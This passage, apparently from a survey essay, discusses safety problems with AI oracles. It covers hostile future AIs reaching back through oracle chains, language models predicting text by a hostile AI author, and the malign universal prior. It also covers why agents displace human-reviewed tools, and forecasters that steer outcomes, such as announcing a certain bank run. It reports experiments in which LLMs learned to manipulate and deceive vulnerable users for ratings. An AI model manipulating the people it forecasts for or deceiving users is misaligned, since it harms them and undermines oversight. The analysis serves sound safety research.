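The commenter suggested that each oracle should find every process in its simulation that computes the same thing as it does, including the other oracle's predictions of it, and blank out the results. This would be like simulating a world in which every attempt to calculate the millionth digit of pi gives 7. Another reader doubted that blanking one oracle's output would mean the other oracle knew about it. Nobody has a general method for recognizing all such processes in a realistic simulation.

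Two oracles can also interfere with each other without any hostile AI. Suppose two companies train counterfactual oracles, and each decides at random, independently of the other, when to hide its oracle's forecast. When one forecast is hidden, people usually still read the other. Each oracle then learns from a world that the other has influenced, and together they may learn the manipulative forecasts that hiding was meant to prevent. This could happen to fairly simple predictors, since it requires only repeated training on a world that responds to forecasts.

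### Breaking the chain

Armstrong's most direct remedy is to score an oracle only when its answer and those of all other oracles that publish within its prediction horizon are erased before anyone reads them. No later oracle can then pass a message back to it. A single random draw would have to trigger all the erasures, because five oracles with independent 1% chances of erasure would all be erased together only once in ten billion rounds. Someone would also have to identify every relevant oracle, including those that other companies or governments keep secret. Even with joint erasure, a hostile AI could arise without any oracle's help and reward an oracle whose prediction horizon extends that far.

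cousin_it came to favour a cheaper way to stop the chain, which is to suspend the use of oracles for N days whenever an erasure affects an oracle with an N-day horizon. Erasures are rare, so operators could insure their clients against the interruption. This also leaves the risk of a single step back in time, from a hostile AI that arises during the pause.

Another remedy is to keep horizons very short. If an oracle predicts only the next few minutes, a hostile AI would have to take control of the outcome and reward the oracle within those minutes. Armstrong thought that oracles with shorter horizons could safely choose from a larger set of possible answers. But people couldn't then ask about next year's harvest or the results of a long medical trial, which are among the questions for which an oracle would be most useful.

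People could also agree on a date that no oracle's horizon may cross. If every oracle had to finish before 1 January 2030, for example, no later AI could use the chain to reach an oracle before that date. Earlier oracles would still be at risk if a hostile AI arose independently before then. cousin_it had objected that a similar precaution would take worldwide coordination and that people would be tempted to break the rule to get longer forecasts.

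Armstrong's last technical remedy combines shutdown with discounting. Suppose an oracle forecasts a price for each month of a year and, after an erasure, earns a monthly score. Each month's score counts half as much as the previous month's, and the oracle loses the entire total if people shut it down before the year ends. With an average score of 0.7, an honest oracle earns a discounted total of about 1.4. A hostile AI that takes over after six months and makes every remaining forecast perfect can add only about 0.009. Helping that AI would therefore lower the oracle's expected total if it carried even a 0.7% risk of shutdown.

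The calculation is less reassuring if the AI takes over in the first week. It also assumes that the oracle cares about the discounted total, and that people have some chance of noticing the takeover and reaching the switch. Armstrong thought it might be easier to protect a shutdown system from an outside AI than from the AI it is meant to control. He thought it best to prevent future hostile AIs, because the chain cannot start without one.

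### Asking a language model for text from the future

The objection also applies to language models, where it doesn't require a reward, an erasure or a deal between worlds. Hubinger and colleagues treat a language model as a predictor of the text that people might collect from the world. In their account, the model treats a prompt as an observation, infers what sort of world would contain it, and predicts what text would come next there. If the prompt is the title of an outstanding paper from next year, the model must estimate who wrote the paper, and the most likely author may be an AI.

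They use chess to explain why this becomes more likely as AI improves. An exceptionally strong game would most likely have come from top human players in 1990, but almost certainly from a computer by 2022. Similarly, someone who asks a model for research beyond what people normally produce may get its best guess at what an AI would write.

This is dangerous if the AI is hostile. Suppose a user asks for a complete solution to the problem of making AI safe, dated next year. The model assigns a 0.1% chance that people will produce one by then and a 0.5% chance that a hostile AI will publish a false solution to manipulate its readers. If these are the only possibilities, the probability that the hostile AI wrote the requested text is about 83%. If the user asks instead for a modest paper that people would have a 50% chance of writing, and the hostile AI's chance is still 0.5%, that probability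 falls to about 1%.

A hostile AI would give up very little by publishing a misleading paper, and the paper could also help it in its own world, so Wei Dai's condition matters much less here. The model doesn't have to be superintelligent for its output to be dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries to write exactly what a malicious superintelligence would write. The researcher would lack much of the superintelligence's skill, but nobody should trust the result. That comparison supports caution, though a weaker model's imitation could contain only tricks that the model could devise.

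They also discuss steering the model towards human authors, for example with a prompt that includes news reports of a war that destroyed the world's chip factories but spared enough safety researchers to continue the work. But if the model assigns a 2% chance to such a war and a 10% chance to the surviving researchers succeeding, the whole story has a probability of only 0.2%. A hostile AI could have faked the news reports, so if there is a 0.5% chance that one already exists, it would still be the more likely author.

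Training only on older data would lower that 0.5%, because hostile AIs were less likely to exist in the past, but the model would know less. Developers could try to remove all AI-written text from the training data so that the model learns to predict only human writing. Even if they succeeded, a hostile AI could persuade people to write what it wanted. Users could also divide a large project into many small requests. If each request had an independent 1% chance of invoking a hostile AI, users would encounter one about every 100 requests on average.

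Hubinger and colleagues also considered a version of the counterfactual oracle in which the prompt says that people were ignoring the model's output because of a random number. But the model might suspect that an AI had tampered with the number, or other AIs in the predicted world might anticipate the output and act on it. The researchers therefore preferred prompts describing worlds with no powerful AI. Their simplest advice was to ask for no more than the model can do, since a more ambitious request makes the model more likely to predict text by a hostile author without improving the answer.

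They saw a limit to the whole approach. Predicting future text is fairly safe if future hostile AIs are unlikely, but dangerous if they are likely, which is when people most need help. Without a way to make prediction safe in that case, the method would work mainly in worlds that were already going to be safe.

The evidence from actual models is mixed. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, an early GPT-3.5 model, wrote an article about the future of AI and attributed it at the end to "an AI writer". That fits the worry that a model may predict text written by an AI, though fine-tuning might have taught the model to identify itself as one. When Hubinger and colleagues asked the same model to judge newspaper excerpts, it often classified those dated after 2022 as inauthentic. Their best guess was that models of the time mostly predicted text from alternative versions of the present, rather than from the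 future.

Much of the training of today's leading systems rewards results instead of matching text, so a prompt doesn't necessarily act as an observation about the world. Hubinger and colleagues warned that their methods would not apply to a model that fine-tuning had turned into something other than a predictor. The objection therefore applies best to models that have only learned to predict text, and to fine-tuned systems to the extent that they still behave like such models. It applies less to Bengio's Scientist AI, which would judge whether statements are true instead of continuing text. However, asking that system to predict a future paper's contents could bring the problem back.

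### A predictor's prior beliefs

A related argument holds that even ideal prediction could give hostile minds control over an oracle's answers. It concerns the Solomonoff prior, also called the universal prior, a mathematical rule for predicting any sequence of data. The rule considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives each one the weight

weight of a program = 2^(−length in bits)

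A program therefore gets about a million times the weight of one that is 20 bits longer. Running time doesn't affect the weight, so a very short program that simulates an entire universe can outweigh a longer one that runs quickly.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that this prior may be "malign", and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in detail. Suppose an oracle uses the prior to predict what a person will type. One program simulates our universe and locates that person's keyboard, which may take a lot of code. Another simulates a simpler universe in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings work out that somebody elsewhere is using the prior to make an important decision, and they simulate that person. They send correct predictions through a part of their universe that a short program can read. Once the predictions matter enough,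 the beings change them to suit their own goals.

Xu estimated that a program for such a universe might need only 10 to 1,000 bytes. The beings could also concentrate on the small fraction of universes where their influence would matter. If that fraction were one in a million, the advantage would be worth about 20 bits. One objection is that a program that gives honest predictions and then hostile ones must be longer than one that gives only honest predictions. Xu replied that nobody has to write the switch into the program, because it follows from the goals of beings that evolve inside it.

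The argument matters for oracles because people might ask them their most important questions. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers asking a predictor what a person in a sealed room would write after thinking for a year. The answer could be very useful, which would also make it worth hijacking.

Critics have questioned whether the simulated beings could carry out the plan. One pointed out that the beings can't observe which part of their universe the program reads as output. So they would have to change large parts of their world without knowing the effect, and a wrong guess would make the program lose its influence. *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024) argues that the beings would also need to understand the prior well enough to control it while using much less computing power than the prior does. A reply agreed that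 they would need a more efficient algorithm, but said that many problems have algorithms that differ greatly in efficiency.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) was partly persuaded by the argument. He had thought that if the prior gave a high probability to being in a simulation, people should accept that conclusion. He came to see a flaw in the prior, which gives a low probability to running on a computer inside the world it predicts. Being connected to a robot or a camera is therefore unlikely under the prior, and hostile simulators can seem to explain it. But the simulators' universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have enormous computing power, and the beings in it would have to care about influencing other universes. He guessed that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice".

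Nobody can run the Solomonoff prior exactly, because it would require unlimited computation. Even so, a review under Xu's post argues that the threat applies to any sufficiently powerful AI that prefers simple explanations and models only what produced its own observations. Matolcsi also thinks the details of the prior aren't essential, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024). In *Better priors as a safety problem*, Christiano writes that fitting a neural network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, which can make the network generalize in ways people wouldn't endorse.

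Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar danger for language models. A model might treat its training data as the output of a simulation, and then predict whatever the simulators would do next. Careful prompts can't rule this out, because anything in a prompt could also appear in the simulation. But for present systems this is the weakest form of the objection. A model doesn't need to consider the possibility to predict ordinary text, so it might never devote any capacity to it. Today's networks also have far too little computing power to simulate a civilization in detail, and would have to reach the idea through abstract reasoning.

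This concern could matter more for a future system that came close to ideal Bayesian prediction, as Scientist AI is meant to do. If the system's prior gave substantial weight to universes with hostile inhabitants, those inhabitants could steer its results, even if nobody had chosen the prior for that purpose.

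## The objection that agents will outcompete tools

A perfectly safe tool protects nobody if people use agents instead. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern gives two reasons to expect that they will. Agents are worth more to buyers because they deliver results without waiting for a person. They should also become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose what to look at, what to compute and what to try will learn more. If Gwern is right about intelligence, banning agents would leave people with worse answers.

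### Results and the wait for approval

People mostly want results and accept advice as a substitute. Gwern points out that a driver wants to be at the destination, not to know the best way there. YouTube once recommended videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next. It then adopted a reinforcement learning method that also accounted for what happened after each recommendation. The method's lead author called this YouTube's biggest improvement from a single launch in two years and said it could "lead the users toward a different state". The gain came from influencing viewers, and designers of oracles try to prevent that kind of influence.

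Human approval also takes time. The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. If it takes a fraction f of the total and becomes s times faster, then

speedup of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Gwern's example is a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. Even an infinitely fast program could only double the speed of decisions. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the formula to chip design. If writing a design takes a fifth of the total time, an AI that writes it 20 times faster makes the whole job only 1.235 times as fast.

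The limit tightens as the AI improves. Suppose an AI takes five hours to draft an engineering plan and a person takes another five to review it. The table shows what happens as later versions get faster.

| AI's time | Review time | Total | Speedup if the AI became instant | Speedup if the company dropped the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 5 hours | 10 hours | 2 times | 2 times |
| 30 minutes | 5 hours | 5.5 hours | 1.1 times | 11 times |
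| 3 minutes | 5 hours | 5.05 hours | 1.01 times | 101 times |

With the slowest AI, both changes are equally attractive. With the fastest, improving the AI saves almost no time because the reviewer causes nearly all the delay. Gwern concludes that a company might then replace the reviewer even with an AI that was worse in other respects. If the 30-minute AI worked alone and had to start again one time in five, it would finish in about 38 minutes on average, compared with five and a half hours with review. This assumes that detecting failures takes little time or effort and that a failed attempt does no harm beyond the lost time.

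Software teams have run into this limit. Boonstra's *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (2026) describes a Google team whose bottleneck moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. In OpenAI's *Harness engineering*, a team reports that it ran short of human time for checking, made human review optional and passed almost all reviewing to other agents.

The formula can exaggerate what an agent would gain. It treats a job as a single sequence of steps, but *Between Spark and Silicon* notes that real work isn't one. Dropping a review saves no time if the team is waiting for something else. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, adds that people must still specify what they want, even when there is a way to check the answers. If two of the five hours of human work on the engineering plan go into deciding what it should achieve, the plan still takes two and a half hours with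 an agent that drafts it in 30 minutes. The agent is then 2.2 times as fast as the tool, rather than 11 times.

People can also use a faster AI to do a bigger job in the same time, which was the computer scientist John Gustafson's answer to Amdahl. For example, a chemist might spend a day examining the ten best molecules a tool finds. If the tool screens a million candidates instead of a thousand, the chemist's work that day becomes more valuable, though it takes just as long. Amdahl's limit therefore matters most where speed decides who wins, as in share trading, and less where one good answer is worth waiting for.

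### When the reviewer makes things worse

Gwern also argues that overseers lose the skill they need, like drivers who follow satellite navigation without thinking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this to an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails. People who must approve one step after another also stop reading closely. If developers then train the system on those approvals as evidence of success, it can learn to write plans that tired reviewers will accept.

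Gwern's main example is advanced chess, in which each player consults a chess program. Garry Kasparov introduced it in 1998, the year after he lost to Deep Blue. Gwern says that grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players, not all of them grandmasters, chose among moves suggested by several programs. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) reports that these human-machine teams, known as centaurs, still beat the best people and the best programs in tournaments between 2005 and 2008. But according to Gwern, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, began to decide more and more games around 2007. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings. In one large tournament in 2017, a program playing alone came first and the best centaur came third.

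A player who improves a weak program's moves can make a stronger program's moves worse, even if the player's own skill doesn't change. Suppose a player corrects half of the program's bad moves but also replaces 2% of its good moves with bad ones. If 20% of the program's moves are bad, the player cuts that share to 11.6%. If only 1% are bad, the player raises it to about 2.5%. The player stops being useful once fewer than about 4% of the program's moves are bad.

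Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning*, describe human intervention in such cases as an "asymmetric error channel", since there is little left to improve and plenty to spoil. They separate two ways of measuring a team's performance P:

gain for the person = P(team) − P(person alone)

synergy = P(team) − the higher of P(person alone) and P(AI alone)

In a review of many experiments, AI help improved people's performance on average, but teams of people and AI did no better on average than the better of the two working alone. A tool can therefore help its users a great deal and still lose to an AI that works without them.

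People may still be able to improve an AI's decisions without knowing when to step in. *Modeling the Centaur* paired a program that imitates human players with a much stronger one. In principle, choosing well between their moves could greatly improve the pair's play, but a chess expert could identify only a small part of these opportunities. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players in ordinary, centaur and program-only tournaments and found that AI made traditional chess ability obsolete. Ciancarini and Pareschi read this work as showing that skill at choosing and tuning programs began to matter instead.

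Correspondence chess gives people days to consider a move, which should prevent most careless errors, and lets them use programs. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* reports that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses. In the final that ended in August 2025, 126 of the 136 games were draws, and ten players shared the title. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) attributes all ten wins to the sudden death of one competitor. With enough time, people seem to do little visible harm to the quality of play, but they also no longer gain much advantage over one another. The result doesn't show how a program playing alone would have done.

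Chess is also an easy case for removing people, because the worst a program can do is lose. In other fields, reviewers may be there to prevent disasters, so counting all errors equally would be misleading. If each of the program's errors were ten times as harmful as one introduced by the player, adding the player would help even the program that errs on 1% of moves, reducing the harm per 100 moves from 10 units to about 7.

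Loss of skill also makes agents harder to supervise, so it is a reason to doubt human approval as a safeguard for both tools and agents. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers should regularly work without AI and that organizations should plant known errors to test the reviewers' attention. Both measures take time, which adds to the delay that gives agents their advantage over tools.

### Choices that could improve thinking

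Gwern considers the argument about intelligence more important. He counts any choice a system makes as an action, including choices about its own computation, and sorts these actions by where they occur.

Some of a network's choices occur within a single computation. A translation network can give more weight to the words that matter most for the next part of its output, a technique called attention. It can also adjust how long it computes if its developers add a small penalty for each extra step, so that it stops once the answer is good enough.

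Others occur during training, when a second program can set the size of each correction to the parameters and make the corrections smaller as the model improves.

A system can also choose its data. Gwern describes an image classifier trained on 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat, which would learn more from another cat than from another dog. Choosing well can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose a material fails above some unknown temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees. Testing at the midpoint of the remaining range each time finds that temperature to within one degree after ten tests, while testing at random temperatures would take about 2,000.

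A search program can design a network by trying versions with different numbers of layers and keeping the one that performs best. Gwern sees no difference in principle between choosing a single setting and choosing the network's whole structure.

Finally, a system can act in an environment and learn from the results. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games and reached professional strength. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which produced positions that had never come up in human games.

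Gwern also argues that gaps in a tool's training data can make it unsafe. Skilled people avoid disastrous mistakes, so a model trained only on their behaviour may never see what follows one. Go programs trained only on human games had trouble with strategies so bad that no person in the data had tried them. Errors can also compound when they lead to unfamiliar situations. A system that errs on 1% of steps but always recovers makes one error in 100 steps on average. If its first error instead makes every later step wrong too, the average is about 37. Compounding matters for a long sequence of moves, but much less for an oracle that answers unrelated questions, because an error in one answer doesn't affect the next.

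### The superset proof

Gwern supports the argument with what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can choose to take no action except to communicate, and it then behaves exactly like a tool. Every policy open to a tool (a rule for what to output in each situation) is therefore also open to an agent. The best policy in a larger set can't be worse than the best in a smaller set that it contains:

highest V among agent policies ≥ highest V among tool policies

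Here V is the value of the results. The sign allows for equality, and Gwern accepts that someone could agree with the proof and still think agents are no more intelligent than tools.

Gwern concedes that an agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and that its extra flexibility can require far more computing power in training. More possible policies also generally take more data to compare. A tool that chooses one of ten answers has ten options, while an agent that chooses one of ten actions at each of ten steps has ten billion possible sequences. He expects agents to outcompete tools eventually, but a tool may be better when data or computing power is limited.

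The agent also benefits from experimenting only if it can use the results for long enough. Suppose an established treatment cures 60% of patients. A new one has a 25% chance of curing 70% and a 75% chance of curing only 50%. Trying it on 100 patients means five fewer cures on average. If the trial shows which treatment is better, the expected gain is 2.5 cures for every 100 patients treated afterwards, so the trial increases the expected total only if more than 200 patients follow. With only 50 patients left to treat, the best agent wouldn't experiment and would do no better than the tool.

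The proof is also implicitly limited to comparing the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but developers get whatever system their training finds. Similarly, a company that considers 10,000 applicants instead of 100 has a stronger top candidate but may still hire someone worse.

The proof is relevant to safety only if V includes harm. If V measures only success at the task, an agent that succeeds by dangerous means scores as high as one that succeeds safely. If V does include harm, the best agent is as safe as the best tool only because it avoids every action whose harm outweighs its benefit. People proposed tools because it is hard to train a system to do that.

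The power to act may also cost money even when an agent doesn't use it. A bookkeeping agent that can make payments needs protection against thieves taking control of it, and its owner may have to pay for audits and insurance. A tool with read-only access to the same accounts avoids much of this expense. If the agent's extra costs come to c, an agent that never pays anybody is worth the tool's value minus c. It is then not equivalent to the tool, so the first step of the proof fails.

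### Choosing without goals in the outside world

Gwern counts both attention and attempts to influence people as actions, but they raise very different concerns. A translation network can learn which words to attend to from recorded translations, without being rewarded for anything its readers do. A model can also learn to choose how long to compute, pick examples from a fixed collection, or test designs on fixed records without such a reward. All of this seems compatible with the consequence-invariant training that Bengio and colleagues propose, which never selects a model for the effects of its deployed answers.

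They may still carry some risk. A network that searches internally could develop an inner optimizer, and giving the network better control over its own computation might make that search more powerful. Developers can also unintentionally start selecting for outside effects. Gwern thinks this has turned Google Maps, Karnofsky's standard example of a tool, into a "secret agent". Its suggestions change the traffic that it later measures, and Gwern assumes that Google constantly tests variations on users to increase usage.

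A tool can also gain from experiments that it doesn't carry out. In the temperature example, a program could recommend each test and a technician could run it. Choosing the temperatures well would still cut the number of tests from 2,000 to ten, and a person could approve ten tests quickly. AlphaGo needed far too many games for a person to approve each one, but those games took place inside a computer and affected nobody. Approval is a bigger obstacle when a system needs many trials in the real world, as a robot does when it learns to grip objects. Much of the argument that agents will be more intelligent is therefore another form of the argument that they will be faster, because they don't have to wait for approval.

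Some critics of Gwern's argument think tools and agents will specialize instead of competing. One argued in an online discussion that training on fixed data is hard to beat as a way to turn computing power into intelligence. If so, developers could build agents that rely on large predictors for most of their intelligence. How much ability reinforcement learning adds to such a predictor is an empirical question that the superset proof can't settle.

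A participant who worked in high-frequency trading agreed with Gwern that confining AI to advice was too restrictive, but saw many options between advice and full autonomy. Trading programs act on their own within tight limits. Another participant doubted that anyone could write adequate limits for more complicated work, such as management. Limits can make some agents safer, but they are easiest to write for narrow tasks.

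### Who pays when an agent fails

Buyers care about losses as well as speed. Suppose human review costs a company $500 per job and prevents a $1 million accident that would otherwise happen in one job out of a thousand. The review is then worth $1,000 per job on average, so a company that bears the whole loss should keep it. If other people would bear nine-tenths of the loss, the review is worth only $100 per job to the company, which will prefer the unsupervised agent. Liability law can change that choice by making the company pay for the harm it causes, and insurers can change it by charging more to cover unsupervised agents.

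Companies sometimes restore human oversight after giving work to AI agents. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, reports that Amazon's retail business had a jump in outages caused by its own AI agents. Senior engineers there must now approve AI-assisted changes by junior engineers.

Prices work less well for rare, very large losses. Suppose ten companies each accept a 1% annual risk of ruin in return for lower costs. After ten years, about nine of them will probably still be in business, having undercut more careful rivals the whole time. Liability is a weak deterrent against a catastrophe that no company or insurer could pay for, and only rules that apply beforehand would help much.

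Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of extreme losses and worry about many systems failing at once may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, although he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. His argument is strongest where rivals share no regulator or insurer, as in war. He describes a US drone programme that struggled to hire and keep enough pilots, and he saw signs that operational pressure was reducing human control to a formality.

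## Does training for accuracy reward an AI for steering the world?

A forecaster gains from influencing events only if its training rewards it for doing so, which depends mostly on where developers get the outcomes they use to score it.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hospital model that predicts which patients will die. Its developers might train it only on a fixed record of patients from before it existed, whose deaths it can't have affected. Once doctors use the model, a high predicted risk may lead them to withdraw life-saving treatment from a patient, who then dies. If the developers add this death to the data for the next version, they are retraining on an outcome the model influenced. The new version will be more confident that such patients die. But the death is a fixed input to the update, which doesn't favour forecasts for their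 power to cause deaths.

In a third arrangement, the hospital releases each forecast, waits for the result and reinforces whatever the model did to earn a good score. If a confident forecast of death led doctors to stop treatment, it would score better than an uncertain forecast that left the patient a fair chance of surviving. Training could then favour the confident forecast because it helped cause the death it predicted.

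Only this last method, reinforcement on outcomes after release, rewards steering directly. Retraining can lock in a harmful forecast without rewarding it, but retraining does reward steering if developers also keep the versions that did best after release. Training on a fixed record doesn't reward steering, but the record also contains no cases in which the model's answers changed anything. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson 2024) points out that a model trained on historical data might still begin to steer once it knows that its answers matter. A model that searches internally might also choose between predictions by their expected score, even if nobody trained it to.

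### What a score-maximiser would announce

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld and colleagues worked out what a forecaster would announce if it wanted only the highest expected score and knew how people would react. A forecast p gives a probability for each possible outcome, q gives the true probabilities, and S(p, q) is the expected score for announcing p when the truth is q. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, S(q, q) is greater than S(p, q) for every other p, so announcing q gives the highest expected score if the forecast doesn't change q.

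To allow for influence, they add a reaction function f. After people hear the forecast p, the true probabilities become f(p). An honest forecast is a fixed point, where f(p) = p. The score-maximiser announces whichever p gives the highest value of

S(p, f(p))

Changing the forecast p now also changes the true probability. The forecaster can raise its score by being more accurate, but also by making the outcome easier to predict, because proper scoring rules generally give higher scores when the true probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

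Their example is a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Depositors read the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability p, the true probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of these is an honest answer. With the quadratic score, announcing p when the true probability is q earns on average

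S = 2[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] − [p² + (1 − p)²]

| Announced chance of a run | True chance afterwards | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The score-maximising AI announces that a run is certain. This is false, but it makes a run very likely. The AI could have truthfully announced 10% instead. Even an AI that had to be honest would have no reason to prefer 10% to 90%, since both score 0.82. The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models to predict text, gives a similar result. The best-scoring announcement is about 97%, which makes the true chance about 94%.

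One might blame the three honest answers for this, but Proposition 1 in the paper shows that the problem remains when there is only one. Let L_f be the most that the true probabilities can move for each unit of change in the forecast. If L_f is below 1, the world dampens the forecast's influence and has exactly one fixed point, p\*. For every strictly proper scoring rule and every p\* that gives each outcome some chance, there is a reaction function of this kind for which some other forecast p′ does better:

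S(p′, f(p′)) > S(p\*, f(p\*))

For example, suppose the only honest forecast is 80%, and each ten-point rise in the forecast raises the true chance by two points. Forecasting 80% scores 0.68, but forecasting 90% raises the true chance to 82% and scores 0.692.

Theorem 2 shows that such cases are typical. If the scoring rule is smooth and the reaction function is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth distribution, then with probability 1 no forecast that gives every outcome a nonzero probability is both honest and score-maximising. A tiny departure from an honest forecast loses almost no accuracy, so it raises the expected score if it makes the outcome even slightly more predictable. Honesty is optimal only if the gain from added predictability is exactly zero.

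Theorem 3 limits the size of the misreport:

‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ L_f L_G / γ

The left side is the distance between the forecast and the truth. G(p) = S(p, p) is the expected score of an honest forecast, L_G is its steepest slope, and γ is its smallest curvature. The error is therefore small if people barely react to forecasts, or if the score penalizes inaccuracy heavily compared with how much it rewards predictable outcomes. For a yes-or-no question with the quadratic score, the error is at most half of L_f. In the 80% example, this bound is ten percentage points and the actual error is eight.

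For questions with two outcomes, a better scoring rule can make the error as small as designers like. But to keep the error below 0.01 when L_f is 1, the rule that Oesterheld and colleagues construct makes accuracy near two-thirds about 130,000 times as important as accuracy near one-half. A model trained on it might hardly learn to forecast probabilities near one-half. The rule also still favours either the highest or the lowest of several honest answers. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction function with a given L_f.

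They simulated questions with five outcomes and random linear reaction functions to see how large the errors might be. In the 948 runs that finished, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the truth averaged 0.100, roughly the distance produced by moving seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. In a quarter of the runs, it was above 0.138. Real readers don't respond at random, so these figures show only that the errors needn't be tiny.

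### Training that ends at an honest answer

These theorems describe a forecaster that already chooses its announcement for the score it will bring about. They don't show that training produces one. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that several common methods lead to honest answers, because each method holds the truth fixed while it improves the forecast. In repeated retraining, developers release a forecast, observe what happens and fit the next forecast to it:

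next forecast = the p that maximizes S(p, f(last forecast)) = f(last forecast)

Suppose the newspaper's AI starts by announcing a 50% chance of a run. That announcement makes the true chance 47.6%, so the AI announces that next, and the forecasts keep falling towards 10%. If it starts at 65%, they rise towards 90%. Small corrections by gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, also lead to honest answers under suitable conditions. So does no-regret learning, which aims to do about as well over time as the best fixed policy. A prediction market gets close to honest answers if each trader is small.

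Such a loop can still end at a bad answer, as with the grocer's loaves. Here the starting point determines whether the answer is 10% or 90%, and perhaps nobody has thought about where to start.

Developers may also want an honest model to steer the world toward outcomes it can predict accurately. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on models that change their own data. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the other model would itself produce. Kehrenberg and colleagues call the optimal model typically more desirable, because its loss is lowest. In the bank example, the optimal model announces that a run is certain, so part of the field is aiming for the kind of steering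 that safety researchers fear. The optimal model is usually much harder to find than a stable one, because developers must learn how the world would respond to many different models, and this difficulty gives some protection.

It is also not obvious that careful developers should avoid influenced data altogether. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. They also find that retraining a model on data its predictions have distorted can improve the guarantees on how well the model will do with new people. A company might therefore retrain on such data purely for accuracy.

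### Experiments on hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) reported the first experiments on whether learning algorithms exploit their influence over their own data. They call an incentive hidden if it exists but the algorithm wouldn't learn to follow it, even with unlimited capacity and training. They worried that a harmless-looking change to the algorithm could lead it to follow the incentive.

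In one test, a program repeatedly predicted two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one number removed the randomness from the other at the next step. This made the next step easier but added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error on the current step. When trained by ordinary gradient descent, the program predicted zero and so didn't make the next step easier, as we would expect from Demski's argument about supervised learning.

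The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The loss function stayed the same, but learners in large populations often began to sacrifice accuracy now for easier predictions later. Learners that had made their later predictions easier had lower losses when the best were chosen for copying.

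A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent played against its own previous move. Defecting gained the agent half a point in the current round but lost it one point in the next. The algorithm counted only the current reward, so it should have defected, and it did when there was no selection between learners. Population-based training again led many agents to cooperate with their future selves. Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, cooperated in 10 of 30 runs even without selection, though only from an unusual starting point chosen by the researchers. It mostly repeated its last move, so it tended to cooperate just after it had cooperated, when rewards were high, and it attributed those rewards to cooperating.

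Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing people an article made them more interested in its topic, and people who disliked what they saw used the service less. Selecting for accuracy among 20 recommenders made predictions improve faster, but it also changed users' interests more. For a given level of accuracy, selection increased this change only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, apparently because weaker ones couldn't exploit the incentive.

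One remedy, called context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its manipulation. This brought behavior in both simple tests close to normal, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't help in the news simulation, where the copies diverged and required different predictions.

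In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else, which would make the problem hard to notice in average results. The experiment shows that language models can find and use influence over people when training rewards the result. It doesn't show that a model trained to forecast accurately would do the same, because the reward was approval rather than accuracy.

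### How developers train forecasting models

Most published forecasting models of 2025 and 2026 learn from a fixed record, even when developers use reinforcement learning. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), a model wrote several forecasts for each of many resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket. The researchers ranked the forecasts by how close they came to the outcome and trained the model to prefer the closer ones. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a way to generate many training questions from daily news.

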